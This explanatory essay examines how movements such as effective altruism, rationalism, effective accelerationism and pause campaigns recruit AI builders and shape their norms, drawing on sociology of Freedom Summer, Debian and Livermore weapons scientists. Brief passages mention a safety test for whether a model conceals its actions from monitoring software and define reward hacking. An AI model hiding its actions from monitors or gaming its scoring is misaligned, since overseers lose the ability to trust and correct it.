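# How Ideological Online Movements Recruit AI Builders and Shape Their Norms

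## Which movements are these, and how can they reach an engineer's work?

Builders, the engineers and researchers who make AI systems, often follow or belong to online communities with firm views about what the technology is for. Such a community is a movement when its members share a cause and claim the community as part of who they are. Some movements believe AI could end in catastrophe, while others believe delay is the greater danger. Critics in a different tradition point to harm that AI already does. None of these groups has authority over AI companies, so apart from lobbying and funding, they influence AI systems through the people who build them.

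One of those people might be an engineer at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, running the last safety tests before a release. One test checks whether the model conceals its actions from the software that monitors it. The first result is bad, two repeats are good, and the engineer suspects that the test itself may be faulty. The average is just within the limit set by company policy. Investigating properly would take a week. The engineer can sign off, ask for the week, or write up the doubt and leave the decision to someone senior.

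People outside the company may influence the engineer's choice, though they have no vote on it. A friend from a university effective altruism group may ask over dinner how the release is going. A forum essay the engineer read years earlier may have given them the idea that a model able to deceive people would also pass most tests. Their social media feed may be full of jokes about people who want to slow everything down. The engineer's manager, the launch date and the value of the engineer's shares also affect the choice, probably more.

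In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources attributed much of their alarm to how the models behaved in internal tests. Engineers can therefore become worried without a movement's influence, which complicates claims about what movements do.

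### The movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. The name dates from 2011, and *Effective altruism*, an encyclopedia-style article on doc.surf, says that altruist, rationalist and futurist communities had begun to converge a few years earlier. The movement's own introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, credits Oxford scholars with formalising the idea. It counts tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, working on causes that range from malaria nets to factory farming. Members look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values, qualified because only a couple of hundred researchers worked on it at the time of writing, while tens of thousands worked on making AI more powerful. Members meet on the EA Forum, at conferences and in university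 groups.

EA's advice to builders is fairly specific. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the EA career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that some safety, security and policy jobs at the labs are among the most useful anywhere. It says builders should generally avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, and should be willing to leave if they conclude that their work does harm. An employee might also act as part of the company's "conscience" by raising complaints or, as a last resort, resigning. 80,000 Hours treats the warning against speeding up AI as a rule of thumb with exceptions, and acknowledges that some people think no exception is acceptable.

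The rationalist community grew up around Overcoming Bias, a blog that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and then its successor, the forum LessWrong. Its stated concern is clear reasoning, but dangerous AI was also an early interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the subject in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises Yudkowsky's position as the view that any superintelligence that grows out of current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. Many rationalists are less certain. The community asks a builder to put probabilities on beliefs, to follow an argument to an odd conclusion if the steps hold, and to be suspicious of reassuring test results.

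Effective accelerationism (e/acc) holds that faster technological progress, especially in AI, is a moral good. It began on Twitter (now X) in May 2022 with a post by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* arg, from thermodynamics, that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that intelligence and markets are such arrangements, and that central control hinders them. Followers gather in live audio rooms on X. The movement urges engineers to build and not to slow down out of fear. Its founders do not dismiss technical safety work, and Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, has called "reliability engineering" valuable. An e/acc engineer could want the faulty test repaired as much as anyone and still object to delaying a release over a speculative danger.

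Developers of open models publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. They carry on an argument that open-source programmers made around 2000. According to The New Atlantis, those programmers insisted that nobody should restrict the use of their public code or hold them liable for what users did with it. Open-model developers meet mostly where they work, on sites for sharing code and models such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Many are there for useful software and would not claim a cause, so "movement" fits them loosely. Those who do have a cause ask builders to publish their work and let strangers check it. Outsiders could then repeat the doubtful test themselves, but nobody could recall the weights if the test turned out to have been right.

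AI ethics critics work on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They describe its central belief as the view that AI systems do harm because they encode and enlarge injustices in the society around them, and that better mathematics alone will not fix this. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender are among its best-known researchers. Much of the community meets at academic conferences, particularly the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Its members ask builders whose interests a system represents, and want the people it affects to have a say in its design. Faced with the engineer's test, a critic might ask why the release checklist includes a test for scheming but none for harms such as wrongful refusals of benefits.

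Campaigners for a pause want frontier development to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Joep Meindertsma put a job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and the group now has chapters in about a dozen countries and a public Discord server. It keeps to lawful protest. Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience, though both groups reject violence, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Newer campaigns differ in their demands. Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) describes one that wants every major lab's chief executive to promise a pause if all the other major labs credibly do the same. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers a walkout in October across 50 cities and campuses, though only about two dozen people stood outside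 OpenAI's office. These campaigns address their demands to executives and legislators, and ask little of engineers directly. However, in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, on hunger strike outside Anthropic, calls on the company's employees as well as its managers to stop what they are doing.

Several of these groups overlap. EA and the rationalists share many people and an interest in AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Pause campaigning began partly in the same circles. Barten and Meindertsma made their case about extinction risk on the EA Forum, and PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training more powerful models for six months. Pause campaigners have since found other allies. Irreplaceable, the organiser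 of the October walkout, lists a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March among the partners on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. E/acc and the open-model developers share a dislike of central control, though developers can publish weights without holding e/acc's views on thermodynamics.

AI safety and AI ethics are further apart than their subjects would suggest. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Each side also criticises the other. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while engineers complain that calls for "justice" seldom specify what to change in a model. The 83.1% figure calls for caution because the study sorted authors by the keywords in their papers,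 and about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. The study also covers only co-authorship, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of builder avoid each other inside a company.

Many builders belong to none of these groups. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to both EA and e/acc, states that the great majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. It gives no count, but an engineer can be cautious without being an effective altruist, or work fast without ever having heard of e/acc.

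### Norms, rules and ties

*Affiliation* covers any tie to a movement, from reading its forum to taking its funding or calling oneself a member. *Identity* is narrower. It means seeing oneself as "one of us" and taking praise or mockery of the group partly as one's own. The investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures displayed an identity, or at least wanted to seem to have one, when they added "e/acc" to their online names or profiles. EA's introduction uses a much broader standard, counting anyone who tries to find better ways to help others as a participant, which would include many people who have never heard of EA. A claim about how "effective altruists" at a lab behave therefore means little unless readers know which kind of tie it refers to.

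A *norm* is a shared expectation about what one ought to do, backed by the approval or disapproval of people whose opinions matter to us. It works only if people have some idea of what others think, which they can learn from a public statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who reads the list of signatories learns that worrying about speed is respectable. The statement offers less guidance on the week's delay because, as Fortune (2026) noted, it does not call on any company to slow down now. The signatories also include Anthropic's chief executive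 and OpenAI's chief scientist, so any approval it conveys comes from employers as much as from any movement.

Unlike a norm, a company rule belongs to management, which writes it, can change it, and can dismiss people who break it. Courts and regulators enforce a law whether or not the engineer's friends care about it. A professional code, such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery, comes from a body that represents an occupation. But most software engineers need no licence to work, so they seldom lose their livelihood for breaking the code, as a doctor might. Norms matter most where rules, laws and codes give no guidance. In the case of the doubtful test, the policy covers what to do above and below the limit, but not how closely to examine a pass that the engineer does not trust.

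Norms can also turn into rules. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of written safety commitments for increasingly capable models, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar structures. An engineer may then follow the rule simply because it is the rule, which makes the movement's influence hard to see from the engineer's conduct.

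### Four routes to one decision

Suppose the engineer asks for the week. A movement could have contributed to that request by affecting who holds the job, what that person believes, what other people will think of them, or which ideas come readily to mind.

*Selection* is the effect of who joins and who leaves, rather than of any change in those who stay. The engineer might have taken the testing job on the advice of 80,000 Hours and been just as cautious on the first day. Selection can also work against a movement's aims. If its advice keeps worried people out of capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able, a larger share of the people doing that work will be comfortable with speed, even though nobody has changed their mind. Evidence for selection would be a difference in views that exists at hiring and doesn't change afterward, or a run of departures mostly among people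 who share one opinion.

Belonging to a group can also change a person's beliefs or conduct, a process called *socialisation*. An engineer who was indifferent to AI risk might spend a year in a reading group on the subject and come to regard a failed run as a warning. To show that the group caused the change, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they joined, and compare them with similar people who did not join. A course with more good applicants than places would suit such a study, since those who narrowly missed a place make a fair comparison. Employers can socialise people too. 80,000 Hours reports that some of the people it consulted warned against joining a lab because newcomers might stop worrying through being around their colleagues rather than through argument. So a change of view after hiring does not by itself show which group caused it. A later section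 discusses how far the data can separate selection from socialisation.

*Sanction* means reward and punishment by other people, such as praise, ridicule, a lost friend or a refused grant. The engineer might ask for the week because friends would think less of anyone who waved the result through, or might keep quiet for fear of being called a "decel", e/acc's word for someone who wants to slow technology down. Ridicule from strangers whose opinion the engineer does not value would not have this effect. Mockery was part of e/acc from the beginning. In the conversation transcribed as *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) on diyhpl.us, Beff Jezos recalls that the founders started "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that". Movements also discipline their own people. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American sister organisation, told Goldman "I kicked them out" of the activists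 who went on to found Stop AI. Neither case shows that any builder changed course. Evidence of that would be people answering differently in public and in an anonymous survey, or a documented loss that resulted from something a builder said and made others more careful.

The last route needs no membership, because movements *supply* arguments, vocabulary and methods that anyone can pick up. The engineer might write in the message that the model is "reward hacking", meaning scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, listed this among its five problems, and both *What is effective altruism?* and Roytburg and Miller connect that agenda with the movement's concerns. The borrowing is plainer in career decisions. A researcher about to join a frontier lab's safety team in January 2025 posted *Reasons for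 and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*. One of the reasons in favour was "career capital", 80,000 Hours' term for skills, connections and credentials that help later on.

A distinctive term or method that appears first in a movement's writing and later in a lab's documents, with a known person or text linking the two, would be good evidence that the movement supplied it. Even then, the term may have spread because it was useful, since engineers see models cheat on tests every week and would have needed some word for it. The arguments may also come after the decision. Citation Needed maintains that EA and e/acc both give a "thin philosophical veneer" to what the industry wanted to do anyway, and the career post fits that reading about as well as it fits a sincere weighing of reasons. Cases in which a builder acts on a movement's argument against their own interest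 are more informative, such as turning down a salary or asking for a week's delay when everyone else wants to ship.

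## What do earlier technical communities show?

Sociologists studied how movements recruit, and how trades shape the people in them, long before frontier labs existed. One of the best-known recruitment studies concerns the volunteers whom civil rights groups brought to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to register Black voters. Most were white students from northern universities. The work was unpaid and dangerous, white supremacists murdered three civil rights workers early in the project, and many applicants never went.

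### Who joins, and who turns up

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used application forms from the Freedom Summer project to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 who applied but did not go, about a quarter of the total. All of them had volunteered, so a lack of sympathy for the cause could hardly explain who dropped out. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. McAdam argues that strong belief makes people willing to take part, while past activism and supportive friends get them to act on it.

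The forms don't show why the ties mattered. A student with several friends on the project may have found it embarrassing to back out, or may have had those friends because of a deeper commitment than the form recorded. The summer also changed those who went. McAdam's later book on the volunteers, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, describes them as "resocialized and radicalized" by what happened in Mississippi. But the comparison of applicants is mainly evidence of selection, since it concerns who went. Taking a job on a frontier lab's safety team is much weaker evidence of commitment, because the volunteers gave up a summer's earnings, whereas someone who joins such a team on a friend's advice may also get a large salary.

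David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson had asked more broadly, in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), why only some of the people who sympathise with a movement join it. Earlier writers had looked to psychological explanations, such as frustration or a need to belong. Snow and his colleagues looked instead at how recruits had met the movement, using published case studies and Snow's fieldwork in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement then growing in the United States. Most recruits already knew a member, often a friend or relative. They also tended to have few commitments that would get in the way, such as a demanding job or a family. Hare Krishna was an exception because it expected members to cut themselves off from their old lives. That left them with few outside friends to recruit, so they approached strangers in public places.

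Later research has largely supported the emphasis on friends. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, report wide agreement that recruitment happens mainly through personal networks, though organisations and the mass media also play a part. This is also selection, but it begins earlier than in Mississippi, with who gets invited. One person can join while another who is equally sympathetic does not, because only one has a friend in the movement. This pattern may be weaker online for AI builders, who can read a forum for years, and argue with its members, before meeting any of them.

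### Norms that come from the trade

Once people are in a job, a movement's norms compete with those of their occupation. In *Occupational Communities*, Van Maanen and Barley (1982) point out that researchers who study trades call a man at Joe's Garage a "mechanic", while those who study organisations call the same man an "employee". They thought the researchers who study organisations were missing something. Their essay, published as a book chapter in 1984, draws on other people's fieldwork on many kinds of work and their own research on police officers, fishermen and hospital radiology.

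One definition of an occupational community is a group of people who consider themselves to be doing the same sort of work and who identify with that work. They share values and norms that reach beyond the job, and their friendships mix work with leisure. They need not live near one another. The members decide where the community's boundary lies, and outsiders often get it wrong. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, the traditional fishermen divide into two groups that neither work together nor meet socially, though all of them would tell a stranger that they fish for a living. The label "AI engineer" may also cover separate communities.

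Newcomers to a trade learn to interpret things as its members do. A mechanic recognises an engine fault in a sound that a car owner hears only as odd puttering, and police officers keep noticing signs of danger on holiday. Newcomers also learn what counts as doing the job properly. Managers control work through rules and supervision, while members of the trade control it through peer pressure and shared ideas of good work, so conduct that management regards as deviant may be correct by the trade's standards. An engineer who wants another week to investigate a faulty safety test could therefore be a conscientious tester who has not been influenced by any movement.

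A trade's norms seem to hold up best against management when its members are hard to replace. Van Maanen and Barley cite a study of a Scottish firm where, for several years, programmers kept customs that clashed with the rest of the company because nobody else understood the computers. As knowledge of programming spread, programmers lost some of this advantage, and a new occupation, the systems analyst, formed around the parts that were still poorly understood.

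The essay builds its theory from examples, many of them trades with an unusually strong culture, and acknowledges that some occupations have no such community. The examples document socialisation on the job, backed by colleagues' approval or contempt. In these trades, one generation passes its culture on to the next. Many people who test AI models do a job that barely existed a few years ago, with no older generation to learn it from, which may leave more room for a movement to tell them what good work is.

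### Communities that write their own software

Free-software developers publish code that anyone may use, study and change. In *Coding Freedom* (2013), the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman describes how they developed firm views about freedom and law as they learned technical skills. She spent three years living and working among them in the San Francisco Bay Area, and focused on Debian, a free operating system maintained by more than a thousand volunteers.

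When Coleman studied Debian, the project used its New Maintainer Process to introduce applicants to its values. Applicants had to prove who they were, usually by meeting an existing developer, and find a member who would vouch for them. An assigned member then questioned them about Debian's Social Contract, which sets out its promises to users, and about its guidelines for deciding whether a licence makes a program free. Applicants wrote out their own views on these principles and had to show that they could do the technical work. In Coleman's account, those who finished had been through a common ritual of entry and had begun to learn a vocabulary for discussing freedom with other members.

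*Three Ethical Moments in Debian* (Coleman, 2005), an earlier paper, describes this training as only one of three occasions on which developers take up or revise their values. The other two are the legal education they give one another by arguing over licences, and crises. In March 2005, a small group of Debian's release managers and archive maintainers met in Vancouver and proposed that regular releases after the one in preparation should support far fewer types of computer. Other developers were angry about the plan, and also that a few people had worked it out in private. Members who had promised openness in their applications now had to decide what it required of their leaders.

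Fieldwork of this kind shows how a community teaches its norms, but not how much applicants change. Few people would go through the process unless they already liked free software, and those with little patience for philosophy could give up halfway. Applicants may also have written what they thought the examiner wanted to read. Debian therefore both selects and socialises its members, and it can enforce its norms by turning applicants away because existing members decide who joins. No AI movement has that power over a frontier lab, because the lab does its own hiring. Developers of open AI models have inherited some of the free-software ethic, but anyone can publish a model without being examined on that ethic.

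Christopher Kelty's *Two Bits* (2008) explains why such communities care so much about technical details. Kelty, also an anthropologist, did fieldwork among software enthusiasts in Boston, Berlin and Bangalore. He calls them a "recursive public", a group that builds and maintains the means by which it exists as a group. Developers discuss a mailing list's software on that mailing list, and rewrite it if they dislike how it works. They can also settle an argument by writing code or a new licence that puts their view into practice. Kelty found that people who published code under similar terms gave different reasons for doing so, some citing users' freedom and others better engineering. A builder can thus follow a movement's norm without holding its beliefs, because the tools and licences already contain it. This is a very concrete form of the supply route. It is harder to copy in frontier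 AI because volunteers could write an operating system on ordinary computers, but could not afford the computing power to train a frontier model.

In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), media historian Fred Turner uses archives and interviews to trace how American views of computers changed between the 1960s and the 1990s, focusing on Stewart Brand and the people around him. In 1964, student protesters in Berkeley treated the computer punch card as a symbol of the bureaucracy that was processing them. By the 1990s, many Americans thought of computers as tools of personal liberation. Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, first published in 1968, offered tools and books to people leaving cities for communes. He later helped found the WELL, an early online community, and several of his associates wrote for *Wired*.

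According to Turner, Brand's main skill was bringing together groups that would not otherwise have met. Hippies, engineers and, later, corporate executives read the same publications, attended the same events and picked up one another's language. Ideas travelled in both directions, since the commune-dwellers had taken part of their outlook from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, which had grown out of military research. A historical study like this can show how a vocabulary spread, but it has more trouble showing that the vocabulary changed what any engineer built. The route of influence is again supply, in this case of a story about what the work was for. Brand's network depended heavily on editors and hosts who decided whom to include, whereas AI builders can get their stories from strangers on X without an introduction.

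### The weapons laboratory at Livermore

In the talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson says he wanted to know why someone would leave university and spend a career designing weapons that could kill millions. Gusterson, who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved in 1987 to Livermore, California, the home of one of the two American laboratories that designed them. Without a security clearance, he could go no further than the cafeteria, so he got to know the scientists elsewhere. One weapons scientist gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. He also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church most Sundays and joined the laboratory's basketball and baseball leagues. He found dozens of willing interviewees this way, though people recommended by colleagues are probably more at ease with weapons work than people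 who left it.

Gusterson had expected the weapons scientists to be right-wing Republicans. More of them were liberal than conservative, some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about 70% were active Christians. When they explained why they had taken the job, they talked about teamwork, the relaxed atmosphere, the supercomputers and the lasers, and said little about politics. Many also wanted to escape the grant proposals and tenure contests of university life, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. In the interview *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), Gusterson recalls a former Vietnam protester who reasoned his way into nuclear work when other jobs were scarce. The laboratory could therefore attract people with interesting work even if they did not already believe in its mission, and most of them found a justification as they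 joined or after they arrived.

The scientists justified their work to Gusterson by appealing to deterrence. They said nuclear weapons exist to stop countries from attacking each other, so if deterrence works, nobody will ever use the weapons and the people who design them are saving lives. By this reasoning, designing land mines or napalm was worse, because those weapons do maim people. Gusterson told the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that one scientist had said it would be immoral to work on conventional weapons. Most of the scientists also said that Western governments were stable and rational enough to be trusted with the bomb, but that Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not. Some knew little about the case against them. One well-educated designer denied that the United States had made any treaty commitment to end the arms race, which annoyed Gusterson so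 much that he mailed him a copy of the treaty.

Scientists mostly worked through this argument alone. When Gusterson asked each of them whether they had considered the ethics of the job, they repeatedly told him that they had, but that their colleagues did not think about it as they did. The laboratory had no setting for discussing the question together, so a scientist with doubts would have had little reason to suspect that anyone else shared them.

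Secrecy then set the newcomers apart. Investigators looked into their lives before they could get a clearance. Yee's (1998) review of *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson's book on the laboratory, describes this process as a rite of passage. Scientists weren't allowed to discuss their work at home, and one wife learned what her husband worked on only by sitting in on his interview. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) explains that the checks made scientists proud to belong to a select group, but also led them to police themselves. They avoided anything that might look suspicious, such as a meeting of peace activists, where they would have heard the other side.

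Nuclear tests completed the training. Designers competed to get their ideas onto the test schedule, and those who succeeded might work 70 or 80 hours a week as the date approached, with some sleeping on cots in their offices. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and the United States carried out about eighteen a year. Gusterson told Caldicott that the teams became tightly bonded and felt a letdown when it was over. Newcomers served as apprentices until the laboratory gave them a test to run. Each success strengthened the belief that competent people could control nuclear weapons, and in Gusterson's view the scientists extended this confidence to deterrence as a whole. The logic is weak, because a successful test shows that a bomb explodes as designed, not that governments will refrain from using it. But it may have felt convincing after months of work with trusted colleagues.

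The scientists' language also obscured the victims. They called the bomb a "device" and said it "carbonized" people. MIT Technology Review retells Gusterson's interviews with three men who had seen explosions above ground. One found the blast "impressive" and kept his enthusiasm. Another felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons. By the 1980s all American tests were underground, so designers saw little more than flickering needles on their instruments, and younger scientists never had the experience that had changed the third man's mind.

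Critics of the weapons laboratories have questioned whether the scientists did much moral thinking. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, had the impression that most employees had given moral questions little thought. Debra Rosenthal, who studied the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories in New Mexico, wrote that ethics never came up in conversation. Gusterson quotes both in *Nuclear Rites*, and the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, has reproduced the passage. Their accounts are compatible with what Gusterson heard, since others cannot easily detect unspoken moral thinking. However, people may exaggerate their past scruples to a sympathetic interviewer.

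Rosenthal's own interviews contain more open doubt. In the extracts in LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*, an engineer at Los Alamos says that since somebody has to build the bombs, she might as well see that they are made right, then admits she remembers thinking, "This is a cop-out." Three people in one small group at Sandia worked on the same projects but disagreed about how much of their time went to weapons. The technician thought it was three-quarters, a newly hired researcher thought it was about 5%, and an older colleague refused to give a figure because he regarded it all as basic research. LASG chose these passages for its own reasons, but they show that people on the same projects can feel very different degrees of responsibility for the work.

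It is harder to know how much the laboratory changed anyone. In *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson argues that it reshaped scientists' beliefs, vocabulary, fears and joys. But he met them after they had joined, and nobody had questioned them beforehand. A writing course at McMaster University uses the case of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American warhead designer whose aunt had suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima. Sylvia said she had joined partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. By the time of the interview, she felt she was protecting children. She may have acquired that belief at the laboratory or arrived with a version of it.

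Belief in deterrence could also turn scientists against a weapons programme. When the Reagan administration proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield, many American scientists objected. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* reports the historian Sarah Bridger's explanation that a shield might make nuclear war seem survivable and so destroy the moral case for the scientists' earlier work. The shield's supporters included scientists at the national laboratories, who stood to gain from the contracts. This doesn't prove that money decided the matter, but the same moral argument had less effect where it conflicted with the employer's interest.

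### Protest at the laboratory gates

The scientists Gusterson met faced outside pressure. In 1982 police arrested more than a thousand people for civil disobedience at Livermore's gates. Activists also promoted local ballot initiatives and lobbied in Washington, according to Gusterson's dissertation, *Testing times*. Most of the activists came from what he calls the humanistic middle class and were hostile to the Reagan government, so they differed from the physicists in training as well as opinion.

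The protests did affect some scientists personally. MIT News reports that Christians at the laboratory suffered when churches in the area attacked their work. But Yee notes that the churches in Livermore itself took a very different position from their national organisations, so a scientist whose denomination condemned the bomb could still be welcome at a local church. Criticism could also draw colleagues closer. MIT Technology Review quotes Gusterson describing the scientists' passion for invention as "a source of binding energy" when outsiders questioned their work.

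Few scientists changed sides in public. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson names only one public dissenter inside the laboratory in those years. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, told Congress the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. The laboratory's leaders insisted it could not, and in the late 1980s they won the argument.

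They lost it after the Cold War ended. In 1992 Senator Mark Hatfield attached a moratorium on testing to a funding bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted, and Bush reluctantly signed it. The moratorium still allowed up to fifteen tests, and in May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called in the laboratory directors to defend them. She also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban. On the second afternoon one of the directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received as much money as before. The programme that followed began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion. Within about a decade, the laboratory had built a staff consensus around what Gusterson calls in the essay a "180-degree shift in position".

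The protesters helped bring this about, but *Testing times* attributes the laboratory's weakness by the end of the 1980s to Gorbachev's reforms and a series of internal scandals as well as to protest. There is little sign that the protesters persuaded the scientists. The protesters helped change what politicians would allow and pay for, and the scientists then found reasons to think the new arrangement worked, though Kidder kept objecting to parts of it.

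Livermore's scientists were therefore socialised mostly by their employer, which made good use of secrecy, shared effort and an argument already in circulation. Its hold on them was strong partly because leaving was difficult. Much of their work was classified, so they might not be able to show another employer what they had done. By contrast, an AI engineer who has doubts about one lab can often move to a rival or start a company within months.

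## How do effective altruism and the rationalist community bring people into AI work?

Effective altruism and the rationalist community tend to introduce people to the ethics of AI before those people take a job in it. A student may read that AI could cause human extinction years before applying to work on it. By the time a job comes up, people who share that view may have given the student a mentor, several friends and a year's income. Many Livermore scientists, by contrast, took a job because the work was interesting, and settled its ethics as they joined or afterwards.

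A typical path starts with a forum post or a book, continues through a student group, career advice, a grant and a fellowship, and ends in a job. Hardly anyone needs every step, and an experienced engineer can skip most of them.

### Forums, books and friends

LessWrong and the EA Forum are free to read, and nobody needs a degree to post on them. The main requirement is patience with long arguments. Yudkowsky's Sequences, which LessWrong treats as a founding text, run to hundreds of posts. Readers learn a vocabulary and arguments for worrying about AI, and some take both very seriously. One alumnus of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, called the programme the most significant event of their life apart from reading the Sequences.

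In the 2024 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 17.9% of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, the most common answer. Another 15.8% named 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% named a book, an article or a blog. LessWrong had introduced 39.1% of respondents in the 2014 survey, but its share has since dropped below 10%. The researchers also classified 1,196 written answers about how people had heard of the movement. In 373 of them (31.2%), effective altruists had sought the person out, for example through an advertisement or a talk. In another 287 (24%), the person had found material that effective altruists had published. The remaining 44.8% had heard some other way, such as from a friend.

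Friends seem to matter more for becoming involved than for first hearing of the movement. Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9% said personal contact with effective altruists had been important in getting them involved, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. This agrees with the older research on recruitment through friends. However, committed people also make more friends in the movement, so the gap doesn't show whether the friendships or the commitment came first.

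The survey covers the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or factory farming, so it is not a count of AI builders. It also finds respondents through the movement's own channels. About 29% came from a direct email, 18.5% from 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from the blog Astral Codex Ten. When the researchers excluded respondents who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who first heard of EA from that organisation fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Someone who went to one talk, disliked it and never came back would probably not see the survey.

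LessWrong's census has a similar problem. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) asked readers who hesitate to call themselves rationalists to take part, presumably because such people tend not to answer. The reference site Longterm Wiki puts the number of respondents at about 3,000 in 2016 and 558 in 2023. The community may have shrunk, or a smaller share of its members may have responded.

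### Student groups

About 8% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, but 30.6% said a group had been important in getting them involved, up from about 10% in 2014. University groups offer reading, discussion, career conversations and companionship. Many run an introductory fellowship, a discussion course that teaches the movement's basic arguments and then builds on them.

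During an earlier surge of recruitment, a writer on the EA Forum complained that these groups were filtering for the wrong people. Some organisers read introductions from a prepared script and kept notes on newcomers in a customer database without asking them. Others were running groups less than a year after first hearing about effective altruism. A friend of the writer raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying reply, and spent the following sessions building on the claims he had disputed.

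The writer imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice has met plenty of clever people with strange ideas, so she argues back and suspends judgement. Bob is looking for a purpose and would like somebody to tell him what to do with his life. An organiser who has to show ten new committed members by the end of the year will spend more time with Bob. If many groups make the same choice, the movement ends up with more people like Bob, and some of them go on to run groups themselves. Rapid growth would make this worse, because in a movement that doubled every year, half the members would have joined in the past year.

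The evidence for this is thin, consisting of the writer's experience, the stories of a few friends and some conversations with organisers. But the complaint also explains why better evidence is scarce, since groups count the people who stay and seldom find out why the others left. The writer conceded that the drive for commitment makes more sense in AI safety than elsewhere, since one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely think it sounds important.

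The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local groups and runs the movement's main conferences. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, after moderate declines in the previous two years. The number of people taking a first step to explore the movement rose from 47,000 to 58,000. CEA says it worked on the quality of its introductory material as well as its reach, for example by redesigning its website and improving its welcome emails. These changes may well give newcomers a clearer picture, but they do little for someone like Alice, whose trouble begins when she disagrees.

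Other insiders think the culture rewards independent thought too much. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that effective altruists and rationalists admire rigour, moral scruples and "lone genius" research more than skill at building organisations. Both complaints could be right, since a student group may prefer people who accept the basic premises quickly, while the research community later rewards those who argue most carefully from them.

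### Career advice and grants

80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one advice, a podcast, a job board and a headhunting service for employers. Only 3–5% of EA Survey respondents in 2014 and 2015 had first heard of effective altruism through it, compared with 24.6% of the newest members in the 2024 survey. In 2024, 59.2% of all respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a larger share than for anything else.

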